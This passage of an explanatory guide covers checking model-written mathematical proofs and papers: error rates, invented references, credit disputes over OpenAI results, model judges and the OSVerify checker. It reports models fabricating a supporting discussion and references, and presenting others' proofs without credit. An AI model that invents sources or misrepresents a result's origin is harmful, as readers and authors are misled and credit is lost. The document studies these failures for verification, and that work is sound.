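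This way of reading depends on trusting the author with everything else. A referee has less reason to trust a language model, which may present a false premise as a well-known fact in a passage that looks routine.

Mathematicians can also disagree about whether a proof they have all read is valid. *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) reports a study in which 109 research mathematicians judged whether an argument from undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. Their opinions were substantially divided. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept the argument than pure mathematicians, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Most of those who had accepted it did not change their minds when the researchers told them why others thought it invalid.

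Someone who keeps to a verdict after hearing the objection may think the gap is small enough to leave to the reader. The disagreement is then about how much a proof has to spell out, and both sides may have understood the mathematics. The experiment also used only one argument, and mathematicians may agree far more about others. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, gave 94 mathematicians five arguments and found strong agreement that the ones using standard methods were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, both of which they considered unusual.

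A mathematician's reasons are therefore more useful to a non-expert than the verdict. If the mathematician objects to a particular line, the non-expert can ask another specialist whether the objection is serious and whether the author can answer it. A reply of only "looks fine to me" doesn't show which steps the mathematician read.

### Measured error rates

Famous errors show how a mistake can survive, but they are little help in estimating how many papers contain one. In 1935 Maurice Lecat published a list of 500 errors by 330 mathematicians, but it gives no error rate because it has no count of sound papers. Language models have now made it practical to search hundreds of papers for errors.

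In October 2026 MathArena, a project that evaluates models on mathematics, published a search in which OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems from preprints and looked for explicit counterexamples. Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich, one of the researchers, summarized the results in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). He writes that each counterexample was verified and graded by severity, but doesn't say who or what verified them. The paper counts below are calculated from his percentages.

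| Finding | January 2025 to July 2026 | August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.67% (234 papers) | 60.58% (83) |
| Literal gap, but the intention is clear | 27.9% (183) | 21.9% (30) |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.49% (200) | 16.06% (22) |
| Major error, a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% (39) | 1.46% (2) |
| Total | 656 papers | 137 papers |

A search for counterexamples can only find theorems that are false as stated. It would have found nothing wrong with Kempe's paper or Hales's, since both theorems are true. The share of preprints with a seriously flawed proof could therefore be well above 6%. But some authors will correct these errors before publication.

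The improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain because the later rate of major errors comes from just two papers out of 137. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 5%, so the true rate could be close to the earlier one or far below it. If the rate had stayed at 5.95%, about eight papers would have had major errors, and two or fewer would occur only about 1% of the time. Errors with a simple repair also became about half as common, and that comparison involves many more papers.

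Gehrunger thinks that some authors now check their drafts with a model and correct the errors it finds before posting, as many colleagues have told him they do. He adds that models wrote parts of the more recent papers, and that a model may be worse at finding errors in a model's argument. So the recent papers may have improved, or they may contain as many errors as before and GPT-6.1 Sol may be missing more of them.

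The figures slightly favour Gehrunger's first explanation. Over a quarter of preprints in the later period acknowledged the use of AI. If the model had found no errors in a quarter of the papers, and simple errors in the same share of the rest as before, the overall share with simple errors would have fallen from about 30% to 23%. It fell to 16%. This argument is weak if many authors used models without acknowledging it, which is quite possible. A search of the same 137 papers by specialists, or by a model from a different developer, would be a better test.

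If authors are removing the errors that a model can find, the remaining errors will mostly be ones it misses. A reader will then learn very little from running a similar model on the finished paper.

Peer-reviewed AI papers contain many errors too. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, December 2025) used GPT-5 to check 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and the journal TMLR. It looked only for mistakes with a clear right answer, such as a wrong formula, a miscalculation or a table that contradicts the text. One instance of the model listed possible mistakes and another tried to remove false alarms. The check flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers.

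The researchers reviewed 316 flagged mistakes in 60 papers themselves and confirmed 263, or 83%. They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If these rates held for all 2,500 papers, about 3.9 of the 4.66 mistakes flagged in the average paper would be real, and the average paper would contain about 6.5 mistakes, including those the checker missed. These estimates are rough because all 60 papers had at least one mistake that the checker classified as potentially substantive, and planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

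Most of the mistakes were minor, but the checker flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake, such as an invalid proof or a wrong formula in a main result, in 24% of ICLR papers, 31% of NeurIPS papers and 36% of TMLR papers. These figures are not comparable with MathArena's 6%, because "substantive" here includes any mistake likely to confuse a typical reader in a non-obvious way.

The average number of mistakes flagged per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer papers do not fully explain this, because the average also rose when Bianchi and colleagues checked only the first ten pages. Authors may have become less careful, or their papers may contain more formulas and results that can be wrong.

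### How later readers correct the record

Most of the editors Greiffenhagen interviewed accept that referees miss some mistakes, and expect other mathematicians to find the ones in important papers eventually. The errors of Kempe, Voevodsky and Hales were all found, but mostly by people checking the proofs rather than just using the results. Heawood examined Kempe's argument, Voevodsky went back through his own lemma because Deligne was checking his work, and Hales's team had to spell out every step for a computer.

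A mathematician who applies a theorem usually needs only its statement, so an error in the proof of a true theorem won't affect the application. If the theorem is false, somebody may eventually derive a contradiction or build a counterexample, as Simpson did, but people can still disagree for years about whose mistake it is. A long list of citations is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than it seems, because most people who cite a result may never have read its proof.

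A new proof by a different route is much stronger evidence than expert acceptance. Other mathematicians have since given another computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem, and Georges Gonthier has formalized the theorem in a proof assistant. Someone who relies on the theorem no longer has to trust Appel and Haken's original paper.

How quickly an error is found depends mainly on how many people read the proof closely. Suppose each careful reader independently has a 30% chance of finding a particular error, about the same as the BMJ's reviewers. With ten such readers a year, the chance that at least one finds it within a year is about 97%. With one reader every five years, the chance is 51% after a decade. The real chance may well be lower, because readers who trust the same author tend to skip the same steps, as the seminars on Voevodsky's paper apparently did.

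The sign error in OpenAI's October release was found within a day, when the collection was new and many mathematicians were looking at it. Most of the other manuscripts will probably have far fewer readers, as most ordinary papers do. A result's age is therefore good evidence that it is correct only if people have since worked through its proof.

Gehrunger recommends that mathematicians also run their older papers through a model. That could uncover errors in work that nobody is likely to read closely again, but somebody still has to confirm each error and publish a correction where users of the result will see it.

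## Checking the references and whether the result is new

A reader can check a text's references without following its argument. There are four steps, each needing more skill than the one before:

1. **Does the cited work exist?** Anyone with a web browser can usually find out in a minute or two.
2. **Does it contain the cited statement?** This takes patience and access to the full text. A non-expert can often do it if the citation gives a theorem or page number.
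3. **Do the theorem's conditions hold where the text applies it?** This usually takes someone who knows the field.
4. **Has anyone published the result before?** A model can search widely, but a specialist may have to recognize the same result in different words.

A proof can pass all four and still be wrong, because most of its steps cite nothing.

### Whether the cited work exists

The safest method is to search for the exact title, open the publisher's or preprint server's page, and compare the title and authors with the reference. A working link is weak evidence that a reference is correct. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) describes a reference to a paper on "few-shot learning" whose identifier was valid but led to a different paper by different people. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested citation checkers on a mixture of real and false references.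 A checker that tested only whether the identifier worked caught 22% of the false ones.

Finding the title in another paper's bibliography does not prove that the cited work exists either. Ansari traced one nonexistent computer vision paper to the reference list of an earlier preprint, which was later corrected. He suspects that a model learned the false reference from that list.

Most references that look suspicious are only careless. *Testing Our Foundations*, a 2026 audit of papers on computing education, started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed that 30 were invented. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), gives a practical definition of a hallucinated reference as one that an average reader can't match to a paper in a reasonable time, so a wrong year alone doesn't count.

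### Invented references in accepted papers

In January 2026 GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells AI detection tools, reported invented references in papers accepted at the NeurIPS 2025 conference. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, describes how the company found them. Its software looked up each reference on the web and in academic databases, and flagged any it could not find or that only partly matched a real paper. An employee then checked every flagged reference by hand.

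According to Ansari, GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers and listed 100 references from 53 of them (1.1%). He classified 66 of the references as completely invented and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. One listed its authors as "John Smith and Jane Doe". At least three reviewers had read each paper, and NeurIPS had told reviewers to flag such references.

The NeurIPS board replied that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. It suggested that authors might have given a model a partial description of a source and asked for a formatted reference. That could explain many of the 27 mixtures, but it explains the 66 complete inventions less well. The board is right that an experiment's result does not depend on a false entry in a survey of earlier work. But proofs often cite a source in place of an argument, and if that source doesn't exist, the proof is missing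 a step.

GPTZero benefits from concern about invented references, and ICLR has hired it to check submissions, so independent counts are useful. In *Phantom References* (2026), Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem ran their own checker, which counted only nonexistent works and entries with largely wrong author lists, on papers from four conferences. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) covers three conferences on language processing. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, summarizes Topaz and colleagues' Lancet audit of biomedical papers.

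| Count | Papers | Share with invented references |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | NeurIPS 2025 | 1.1% have at least one |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | about 5% have at least two |
| *HalluCitation Matters* | ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024 | 0.28% |
| *HalluCitation Matters* | the same conferences, 2025 | 2.59% |
| Topaz and colleagues | biomedical, 2025 | 0.2% (1 in 458) |
| Topaz and colleagues | biomedical, first seven weeks of 2026 | 0.4% (1 in 277) |

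GPTZero does not seem to have exaggerated, since Russinovich and colleagues found a higher share at the same conference, though their figure is sensitive to false alarms. If a checker wrongly flagged one genuine reference in 200, about 4% of papers with 60 genuine references would have two or more flags. But they also found increases at several conferences after ChatGPT appeared, which a constant rate of false alarms would not explain. The biomedical rates are probably too low, because the audit covered only references with an identifier from the PubMed database, and an invented reference may have none.

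Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*LLM hallucinations in the wild*, 2026) dealt with false alarms by estimating the overall rate of invented references instead of classifying each reference. They looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and measured how far the share without a match had risen above its level before ChatGPT. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, the main preprint server for mathematics and physics, and 1.91% on SSRN, a social science server. They estimate that about 147,000 invented references appeared in four large collections in 2025. This may be an undercount, partly because they accepted a title as real if several other papers cited it.

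Most affected papers have only a few invented references among many genuine ones. If one reference in a list of fifty is invented, a reader who checks three at random will miss it 94% of the time. It is better to start with the references that the argument depends on.

Software can also check the whole list, for about four cents a paper by Russinovich and colleagues' estimate, but a person has to confirm what it flags. In tests by Kim and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91% of the false references without looking anything up, but it also rejected 15% of the genuine ones. Among 1,000 references with 4 invented, which is about the arXiv rate, it would flag about 157, of which fewer than 4 would be invented. Models that could search databases caught more of the false references but also rejected more genuine ones, because they tended to flag an entry as soon as one search found nothing.

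### What arXiv and the conferences now do

In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year suspension for authors who submit unchecked model output. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as a citation to a nonexistent paper or a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers. arXiv typically holds all co-authors responsible. After the year they can ask for reinstatement, but arXiv may first require peer-reviewed work, typically three papers.

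Research integrity experts welcomed the penalty but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Figures from before the announcement support their doubt. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of nonexistent references passed arXiv's moderation. In a sample of biology preprints, 85% of the nonexistent references remained in the published journal versions.

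NeurIPS (2026) tells authors that they are responsible for every reference and that hallucinated citations violate its code of conduct. ICLR requires authors to disclose any use of a language model. Its 2026 conference ran an automatic reference checker and rejected papers with references confirmed to be fabricated, though Kim and colleagues note that the conference reported a significant rate of false alarms. ACL (2026) rejected over 100 papers that it had already accepted, after experts confirmed that some of the papers' references did not exist. The authors have to resubmit through the normal process.

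Authors now have a strong reason to run a checker before they submit, so invented references may become rarer. The checkers that Kim and colleagues tested compare only details such as titles, authors and venues, so a citation to a real paper would pass even if the paper doesn't contain the cited theorem.

### Whether the source supports the step

To check a cited theorem, a reader opens the source, finds the theorem and compares it with the model's version. Theorem numbers often change between a preprint and the journal version, so a wrong number alone is only weak evidence of an error. If the wording is similar, a non-expert can look for conditions missing from the model's version, such as "finite", "closed" or "for large *n*". If the source uses different terms, a specialist has to decide whether the statements match.

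Even an accurately cited theorem may not apply. Suppose a model has to find out whether the function *f*(*x*) = *x* + 1/*x* has a fixed point, a number *x* ≥ 1 for which *f*(*x*) = *x*. It writes: "Since *f* brings any two points closer together, it has a fixed point by the Banach fixed-point theorem." The theorem is real, and a reader can find it in analysis textbooks. It has three conditions:

| Condition | In this case | Met? |
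|---|---|---|
| The set of points has no gaps or missing endpoints | All numbers from 1 upwards, including 1 | Yes |
| *f* never leads out of the set | If *x* ≥ 1, then *f*(*x*) ≥ 2 | Yes |
| One fixed factor below 1 limits how much of any distance remains | The remaining share is 1 − 1/(*xy*) for points *x* and *y* | No |

The function does bring any two points closer together. The distance between 1 and 2 shrinks from 1 to 0.5, but the distance between 10 and 11 shrinks only to about 0.991, and between 100 and 101 only to about 0.9999. The theorem requires a single factor below 1, such as 0.99, that works for every pair, and no such factor exists. The conclusion is also false, because *x* + 1/*x* is always greater than *x*.

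A non-expert can fill in the first two columns of such a table by copying the conditions from the source and looking for the line in the text that establishes each one. If a condition has no such line, they can ask a specialist about that specific condition.

Whether an earlier paper already contains a result may depend on a definition. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes how GPT-5 found a decades-old paper that solves Erdős problem 515. The older paper mentions neither Erdős nor his problem, and its theorem is about "subharmonic" functions. To apply the theorem, the mathematicians had to use the logarithm of a function's absolute value, which falls to minus infinity wherever the function is zero. Some definitions of "subharmonic" exclude such points, so they had to read the paper closely to confirm that its definition allows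 them.

### Erdős problems that were already solved

The search that found this paper began in October 2025, when Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University was browsing Thomas Bloom's database and thought problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* Erdős had posed the problem in a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, too many for a person to check easily. Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used the model to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

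These were useful discoveries, but Kevin Weil announced them as new solutions. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and Weil deleted his post, according to Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026).

Published solutions can be very hard to find. Pommerenke solved problem 1043 in 1961 in a brief remark between two theorems, and most of the work was in an earlier paper in German. Even the review of his 1961 paper in MathSciNet, a standard index of mathematics, does not mention the remark.

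Bloom, Tao and others have since started posting unsuccessful model searches on the problem website. Bubeck and colleagues call these a "soft certificate" that no solution has been published. How strong this evidence is depends on how often such results turn out to be old. In the DeepMind study, eight of the 13 correct answers to the intended question had earlier solutions. If we assume, for illustration, that a search finds an existing solution 80% of the time, it would find six or seven of those eight. About a quarter of the problems for which it found nothing would still have a published solution.

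A model may also give a proof without mentioning that someone else has already published it. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about a kind of error-correcting code that had interested them for years. Its first responses supported a wrong answer with a made-up discussion on a question-and-answer website, but it eventually produced an elegant, correct proof of a lower bound. They later learned that Noga Alon had posted exactly the same proof nearly three years earlier. When GPT-5 Pro was asked in a new query what it knew about the question, its response cited Alon's paper. Readers can run the same check by opening a new conversation, giving the model the statement without the proof, and asking for earlier work.

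### Credit for new results

A theorem can be new even if the main ideas in its proof are not. When OpenAI released ten results by its Astra model on 1 August 2026, it said the earlier literature showed "no progress on the main result" for ten years or more (quoted in Willison, 2026). Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that mathematicians complained about two of the ten results within days.

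One result gives a better limit on how densely balls can fill a space of very many dimensions. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University objected that the proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper of his, and that OpenAI presented this argument as its own in the manuscript. He called this research misconduct. The other result is the first example of a group that is not sofic. Its key step combines ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the manuscript, and mainly blamed the company's publicity.

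Miller's complaint is more serious for a reader of the proofs because it concerns the manuscript and not just the announcement. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. It also removed the claim about a decade without progress, and now describes each result as resolving, or making substantial progress on, "a long-standing open problem".

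Credit was also a problem in OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object. A committee of five experts reviewed the proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote on 25 November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that the submission had passed their tests but that the earlier work behind it "is not properly credited". The committee had held back OpenAI's material while it checked correctness and attribution. It has now released the rest of that material without assessing it, so readers can't assume anyone has checked the credit in those documents.

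### Novelty when the training data are private

In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, Mossel (2026) argues that outsiders cannot tell whether a model reasoned its way to a result or repeated someone else's work. The major commercial developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot search it. Even with access, a search could miss an earlier version that was in another language or formulated differently. A model may also report that it found no earlier source, leading the user to declare the result new. Mossel wants developers to release the data, the training code, the model and the full record of prompts and responses. IBM has released the first three for its Granite models.

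OpenAI published the model's own narration of its thinking along with the ten Astra results. The narration is less than the full record Mossel asks for, and it can't show whether an idea came from a paper in the training data.

Private data matter most for finding out whether the model discovered the result. To check whether a theorem is already in print, a reader needs only the public literature. But some earlier work isn't in the literature. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports that participants in the dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result give differing accounts of private conversations.

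Researchers can lose track of even their own work. The First Proof organizers tried their pilot questions on models beforehand to make sure that no answers were in the training data. Scientific American reports that a partial proof for Martin Hairer's question soon turned up in an archived copy of his personal website. Hairer had overlooked it when he chose the question.

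## Checking an argument in ordinary language, by hand and with other models

Most steps in a proof have no citation, so after checking the references someone still has to check the reasoning. A specialist can do this by hand. A reader who lacks the knowledge or the time can ask another language model, but then has to decide how much to trust its assessment.

### A referee's procedure

A referee can save time by starting with the quick tests, since any of them may be enough to reject the proof:

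1. Restate the claim exactly, with all its conditions.
2. Find the step that carries the difficulty.
3. Test small and extreme cases of that step and of the final result.
4. Look for a counterexample, something that meets every condition but breaks the conclusion.
5. Read the proof line by line.

Restating the claim shows what the argument has to prove. If a problem asks for the smallest possible value, a construction that reaches some value is not enough, because the proof must also rule out anything smaller. Similarly, if a problem asks for all solutions, the proof must show that the ones listed are the only ones.

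The difficult step in a proof can be a single sentence. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, which describes a checking system called OSVerify, counts a gap as critical if the rest of the proof depends on that step and a competent reader could not fill the gap with standard methods. Likely places for a critical gap include a claim "by symmetry" where the cases differ, a case analysis that skips a case, a theorem whose conditions nobody has checked, and an object constructed without proof that it has the required properties.

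### The procedure on a short false proof

Suppose someone cuts a large rectangle into smaller rectangles, with sides parallel to those of the large one, so that no three of the small rectangles have a corner at the same point. An ant starts at the bottom left corner of the large rectangle. For each move, it chooses a small rectangle that has a corner where it is standing and walks along one of that rectangle's sides to the next corner. The problem is to prove that if the ant reaches the top right corner of the large rectangle, it has chosen some small rectangle at least twice.

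A language model's proof began with the claim that every cut runs all the way across the large rectangle, so the pieces are parallel strips. The reason given was that if a cut stopped at a point P inside the large rectangle, the rectangle beyond P would also have a corner at P, so three rectangles would share a corner. The rest of the proof counted the ant's moves across the strips.

The claim covers every way of cutting the rectangle and every route, but it is false without its condition about corners. A square cut into four equal squares breaks that condition, because all four meet at the centre. The ant can walk along the bottom of the lower left square, up the side of the lower right one to the centre, up the side of the upper left one, and along the top of the upper right one. This takes it to its goal using each square once. Any correct proof must therefore use the condition.

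The model used it to show that the pieces are strips. This is the difficult step, because the result follows easily from it. If the strips stand side by side, the ant has to cross all of them, so it chooses each one at least once. It also has to move up at some point, and when it does, it chooses one of them again.

Small cases are enough to test the claim. Two pieces are always strips, but three can be a wide rectangle on top of two squares. The cut between the squares stops at the middle of the wide rectangle's lower side. Only the two squares have a corner there, so this division meets the condition, but its pieces are not parallel strips. The model's argument left out the case where a corner of one rectangle lies partway along the side of another.

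The ant still has to choose some rectangle twice in this division, so the theorem holds here even though the proof fails. As with Kempe's proof, a reader who tested only the final result on examples would have found nothing wrong, so the intermediate claims need testing too.

Everything after the first step of this proof depends on the strips, so reading the rest line by line could not show that the proof works. But when a proof passes the first four tests, only a full reading covers the steps that look routine, and a model may have put a false premise in one of them.

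The example comes from Hard2Verify, a collection of 200 model-written solutions that experts with PhD-level training labelled step by step. The experts marked this solution as valid. The OSVerify team re-examined the collection and changed the labels of five of the 42 solutions marked valid (12%). One of the five relied on a theorem that does not exist.

A good objection includes the faulty sentence, the reason it fails and what depends on it. Someone who could not have found the mistake in the ant proof can still confirm it by drawing three rectangles. An approval gives a non-expert nothing similar to check, so a model's specific objections are often more useful than its overall verdict.

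### Language models as judges

A model judge receives a problem and a solution, sometimes with a marking scheme, and returns a grade or a verdict. This costs little and takes minutes, but judges tend to be too lenient.

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven model judges with human experts on 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading them. Two experts graded each proof where possible, and a third settled disagreements. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, which allowed only minor gaps in the exposition.

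| Judge | Proofs passed | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Share of passed proofs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 9% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 82% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2% | 73% |

The last column and the false rejection rates for GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick are calculated from the other figures, treating the experts' grades as correct. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', but only because its mistakes partly cancelled out. It passed two in five wrong proofs and rejected one in eight correct ones.

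GPT-5.2 Pro's 83% depends heavily on the high base rate of correct proofs. If only one proof in ten were correct, the same error rates would give 21%.

The error rates also varied between subjects. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's grades averaged 0.36 above the experts'. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 graded about 0.15 lower than the experts, perhaps because the two models penalized proofs for leaving out steps an expert would take for granted. All these models are at least a year old, and current ones are probably better judges.

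Some judges also favour a confident, professional style. Gonzalez and colleagues found that judges often gave partial credit for persuasive structure where experts objected to a false premise or a missing assumption. For Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, grading also correlated with how much mathematical typesetting a proof contained (about 0.17 and 0.16 respectively), but typesetting accounts for only about 3% of the variation. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such correlation.

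Stricter instructions may not help much. The team gave GPT-5.2 Pro a marking scheme that penalized using advanced theorems without deriving them, and the correlation between its grades and the experts' barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67. This suggests that the instruction had little effect on the judge's grading. But the experts had graded by the more permissive scheme, so the test could not show whether better instructions would bring a judge's grades closer to theirs.

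### Shared errors and changing verdicts

The judges showed almost no preference for proofs by models from their own family. However, an impartial judge can still share the mistakes of the model that wrote the proof, and different models sometimes made the same mistakes on *IMProofBench*. Using a judge from another developer reduces this risk but does not remove it.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a test on 21 selected proofs. A model that judged each proof as a whole caught eight of the ten invalid ones. It missed proofs that made false claims look rigorous on matters unfamiliar to the model. A stricter procedure, which checked each step separately and traced the outside facts each step relied on, rejected all ten but also failed to verify three valid proofs. The sample is too small to give reliable error rates, but this trade-off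 is common.

A judge may also pass a proof in one conversation and fail it in the next, because models usually choose their words partly at random. The OSVerify team measured this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, on 94 human-graded answers to First Proof problems. A single run rejected about 43% of the wrong answers on average. Only about 30% of the wrong answers failed in all 16 runs, so someone who asked up to 16 times, stopping when the model approved, would have accepted about 70% of them. More than a tenth of the correct answers also failed at least once.

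One remedy is to run the judge many times and reject a proof if enough of the runs reject it. This evens out random variation, but it cannot correct a mistake that the model makes every time. With false rejections capped at 5%, voting over 64 runs rejected no more of the wrong First Proof answers than voting over 16.

### OSVerify: proposing errors, then checking each one

OSVerify separates the search for errors from the decision about whether they matter. It works in five steps:

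1. A model splits the solution in two, and can then split each half again. Including the whole text, this gives up to seven pieces.
2. For each piece, an error proposer lists specific mistakes. It sees the problem and the full solution, and has to explain how each mistake could invalidate the proof.
3. The system merges identical objections.
4. A validator looks at one objection at a time and classifies it as not real, minor or substantial. It does this 16 times for each objection.
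5. The solution's score is the highest share of "substantial" verdicts that any objection received. The system rejects the solution if this score reaches a chosen threshold.

False alarms from the proposer are acceptable because the validator should remove them. Using the highest score makes sense because one substantial error is enough to invalidate a proof.

The design assumes that confirming a suspected error is easier than finding one. When gpt-oss-120b judged whole First Proof answers, it gave a wrong answer a higher rejection score than a correct one about 68% of the time. When it judged individual objections, it ranked a substantial error above a minor or imaginary one about 90% of the time. A stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, determined which objections were substantial, so the 90% figure depends on its judgments being correct.

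The main test used the same 94 First Proof answers, of which 35 were correct and 59 wrong. The team chose a weak model to simulate cases where the problem is too hard for the verifier to solve. They set each method's threshold to reject as many wrong answers as possible while rejecting at most 5% of the correct ones.

| Method with gpt-oss-120b | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers left, out of 59 | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
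|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 0% | 59 | 37% |
| Voting, 16 runs | 35.9% | 38 | 47% |
| OSVerify | 58.0% | 25 | 57% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 62.3% | 22 | 60% |

The single judge scored zero because it rejected more than 5% of the correct answers. A single verdict has no threshold to adjust, so the only way to meet the 5% limit was to accept every answer. The trained validator was trained on labelled objections to other problems.

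The last column comes from the accepted-work formula. The base rate is 35/94, or 37.2%, and OSVerify's false acceptance rate is 42%. With a false rejection rate of 5%, the share of accepted work that is correct is 0.372 × 0.95 / (0.372 × 0.95 + 0.628 × 0.42), or about 57%.

OSVerify would thus have spared the experts 13 of the 38 wrong answers that voting let through. This improvement does not come simply from more computing, since OSVerify also rejected more wrong answers than voting at every amount of computing the team compared. But over 40% of the answers it accepted were still wrong. If only 10% of the answers had been correct, an expert would have had to read about five accepted answers for each correct one with OSVerify and about seven with voting. With this model, OSVerify is useful for deciding which answers an expert should read, but the expert still has to check the ones it accepts.

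The team chose the thresholds using the same answers on which they measured the results, which overstates the performance of every method with an adjustable threshold. With 35 correct answers, the 5% limit allows only one false rejection, so a single unusual answer can change the result. In a more realistic test on problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, they set the threshold using 100 correct solutions to other problems. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 wrong solutions and two of 50 correct ones, while voting rejected nothing. They did not repeat this test on First Proof, so it is unclear how well a threshold would carry over to new research problems.

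A reader can imitate the method with an ordinary chatbot. In one conversation, the reader asks for specific errors, with the exact sentence quoted for each. The reader then starts a new conversation for each objection, preferably with another developer's model, and asks whether the error is real and whether the proof still holds despite it. None of these conversations should include the reasoning of the model that wrote the proof, which could lead the checking model to the same mistake. The reader should also decide in advance how many runs to make.

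### Research papers and stronger models

With stronger models, OSVerify has found mistakes that other reviews of research papers missed. Using GPT-6 Astra, it found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, including papers on unit distances and on Kakeya sets in four dimensions. The main conclusions still held after revision, so rejecting all eleven papers would have misled a reader who only needed to know whether the theorems were true.

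Another case was a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that twelve rounds of AI review with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found one and suggested corrections for the three places it affected.

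If each of the twelve reviews had independently had a 30% chance of finding the error, all twelve would have missed it only about 1% of the time. Either each review had a much smaller chance, or the reviews tended to miss the same things. In both cases, twelve clean reviews were far weaker evidence that the argument was correct than you would expect from twelve reviews.

In a third case, Q. Tang used AI to help write a manuscript on a conjecture that Joel Kamnitzer presented in 2022. OpenAI's coding agent Codex reviewed the proof, and OSVerify then found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro repaired it, three more AI reviews found no problems, but OSVerify found another error that broke the proof.

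These reports come from people connected with the tool. Shurui Liu wrote the *Notes* and co-authored both the OSVerify paper and the Manin proof. He warns readers that the *Notes* are biased. Experts confirmed the mistakes in the OpenAI preprints, so there is little reason to doubt them, but it is unclear how typical these cases are. Neither account reports how many of OSVerify's objections to these papers were false alarms, or how often it approved a paper that later turned out to be wrong.

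### Whether a good record justifies trust

Tanswell and Berg (2025) argue in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* that even if a future model made no mistakes on any test anyone had devised, its claim that a theorem is true would not give a mathematician proper mathematical justification for believing the theorem.

The argument starts from a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein. In the puzzle, an operation called "quus" gives the same result as addition until the total exceeds some number larger than anyone has ever used, and then gives a different result. No calculation a person has done so far can show whether they learned addition or quus.

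A model also learns from a finite number of examples, which fit many different rules. It might have learned a rule that matches the mathematicians' concept in every test but differs in the next proof. Tanswell and Berg imagine a model for which 2 + 2 is 4 except on line 1,389 of a proof, where it is 5. Similarly, a model used as a judge could disagree with the experts on the next argument even if its verdicts have always matched theirs.

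They accept that a good record could make us almost completely certain. But they compare this certainty to what the Miller–Rabin test provides, which can show that a large number is prime with as small a chance of error as the user likes. Mathematicians do not count the result as a proof, even though it may be less likely to be wrong than a long traditional proof.

People also learn addition from a finite number of examples. Tanswell and Berg reply to this objection that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows they rarely learn different concepts and can easily correct the difference when they do. Models have no such background, and Tanswell and Berg think they already behave in strange and unpredictable ways.

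This reply depends on how models behave, and much of the article's evidence comes from GPT-4 and earlier systems. In the newer *IMProofBench* results, logical errors of a kind that human authors also make were much more common than misunderstood concepts.

If a proof can be checked, nobody has to rely on the model's track record. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, consider two identical papers, one by a person and one by a model. If a specialist follows every step of a proof, the steps justify the theorem regardless of who or what wrote them.

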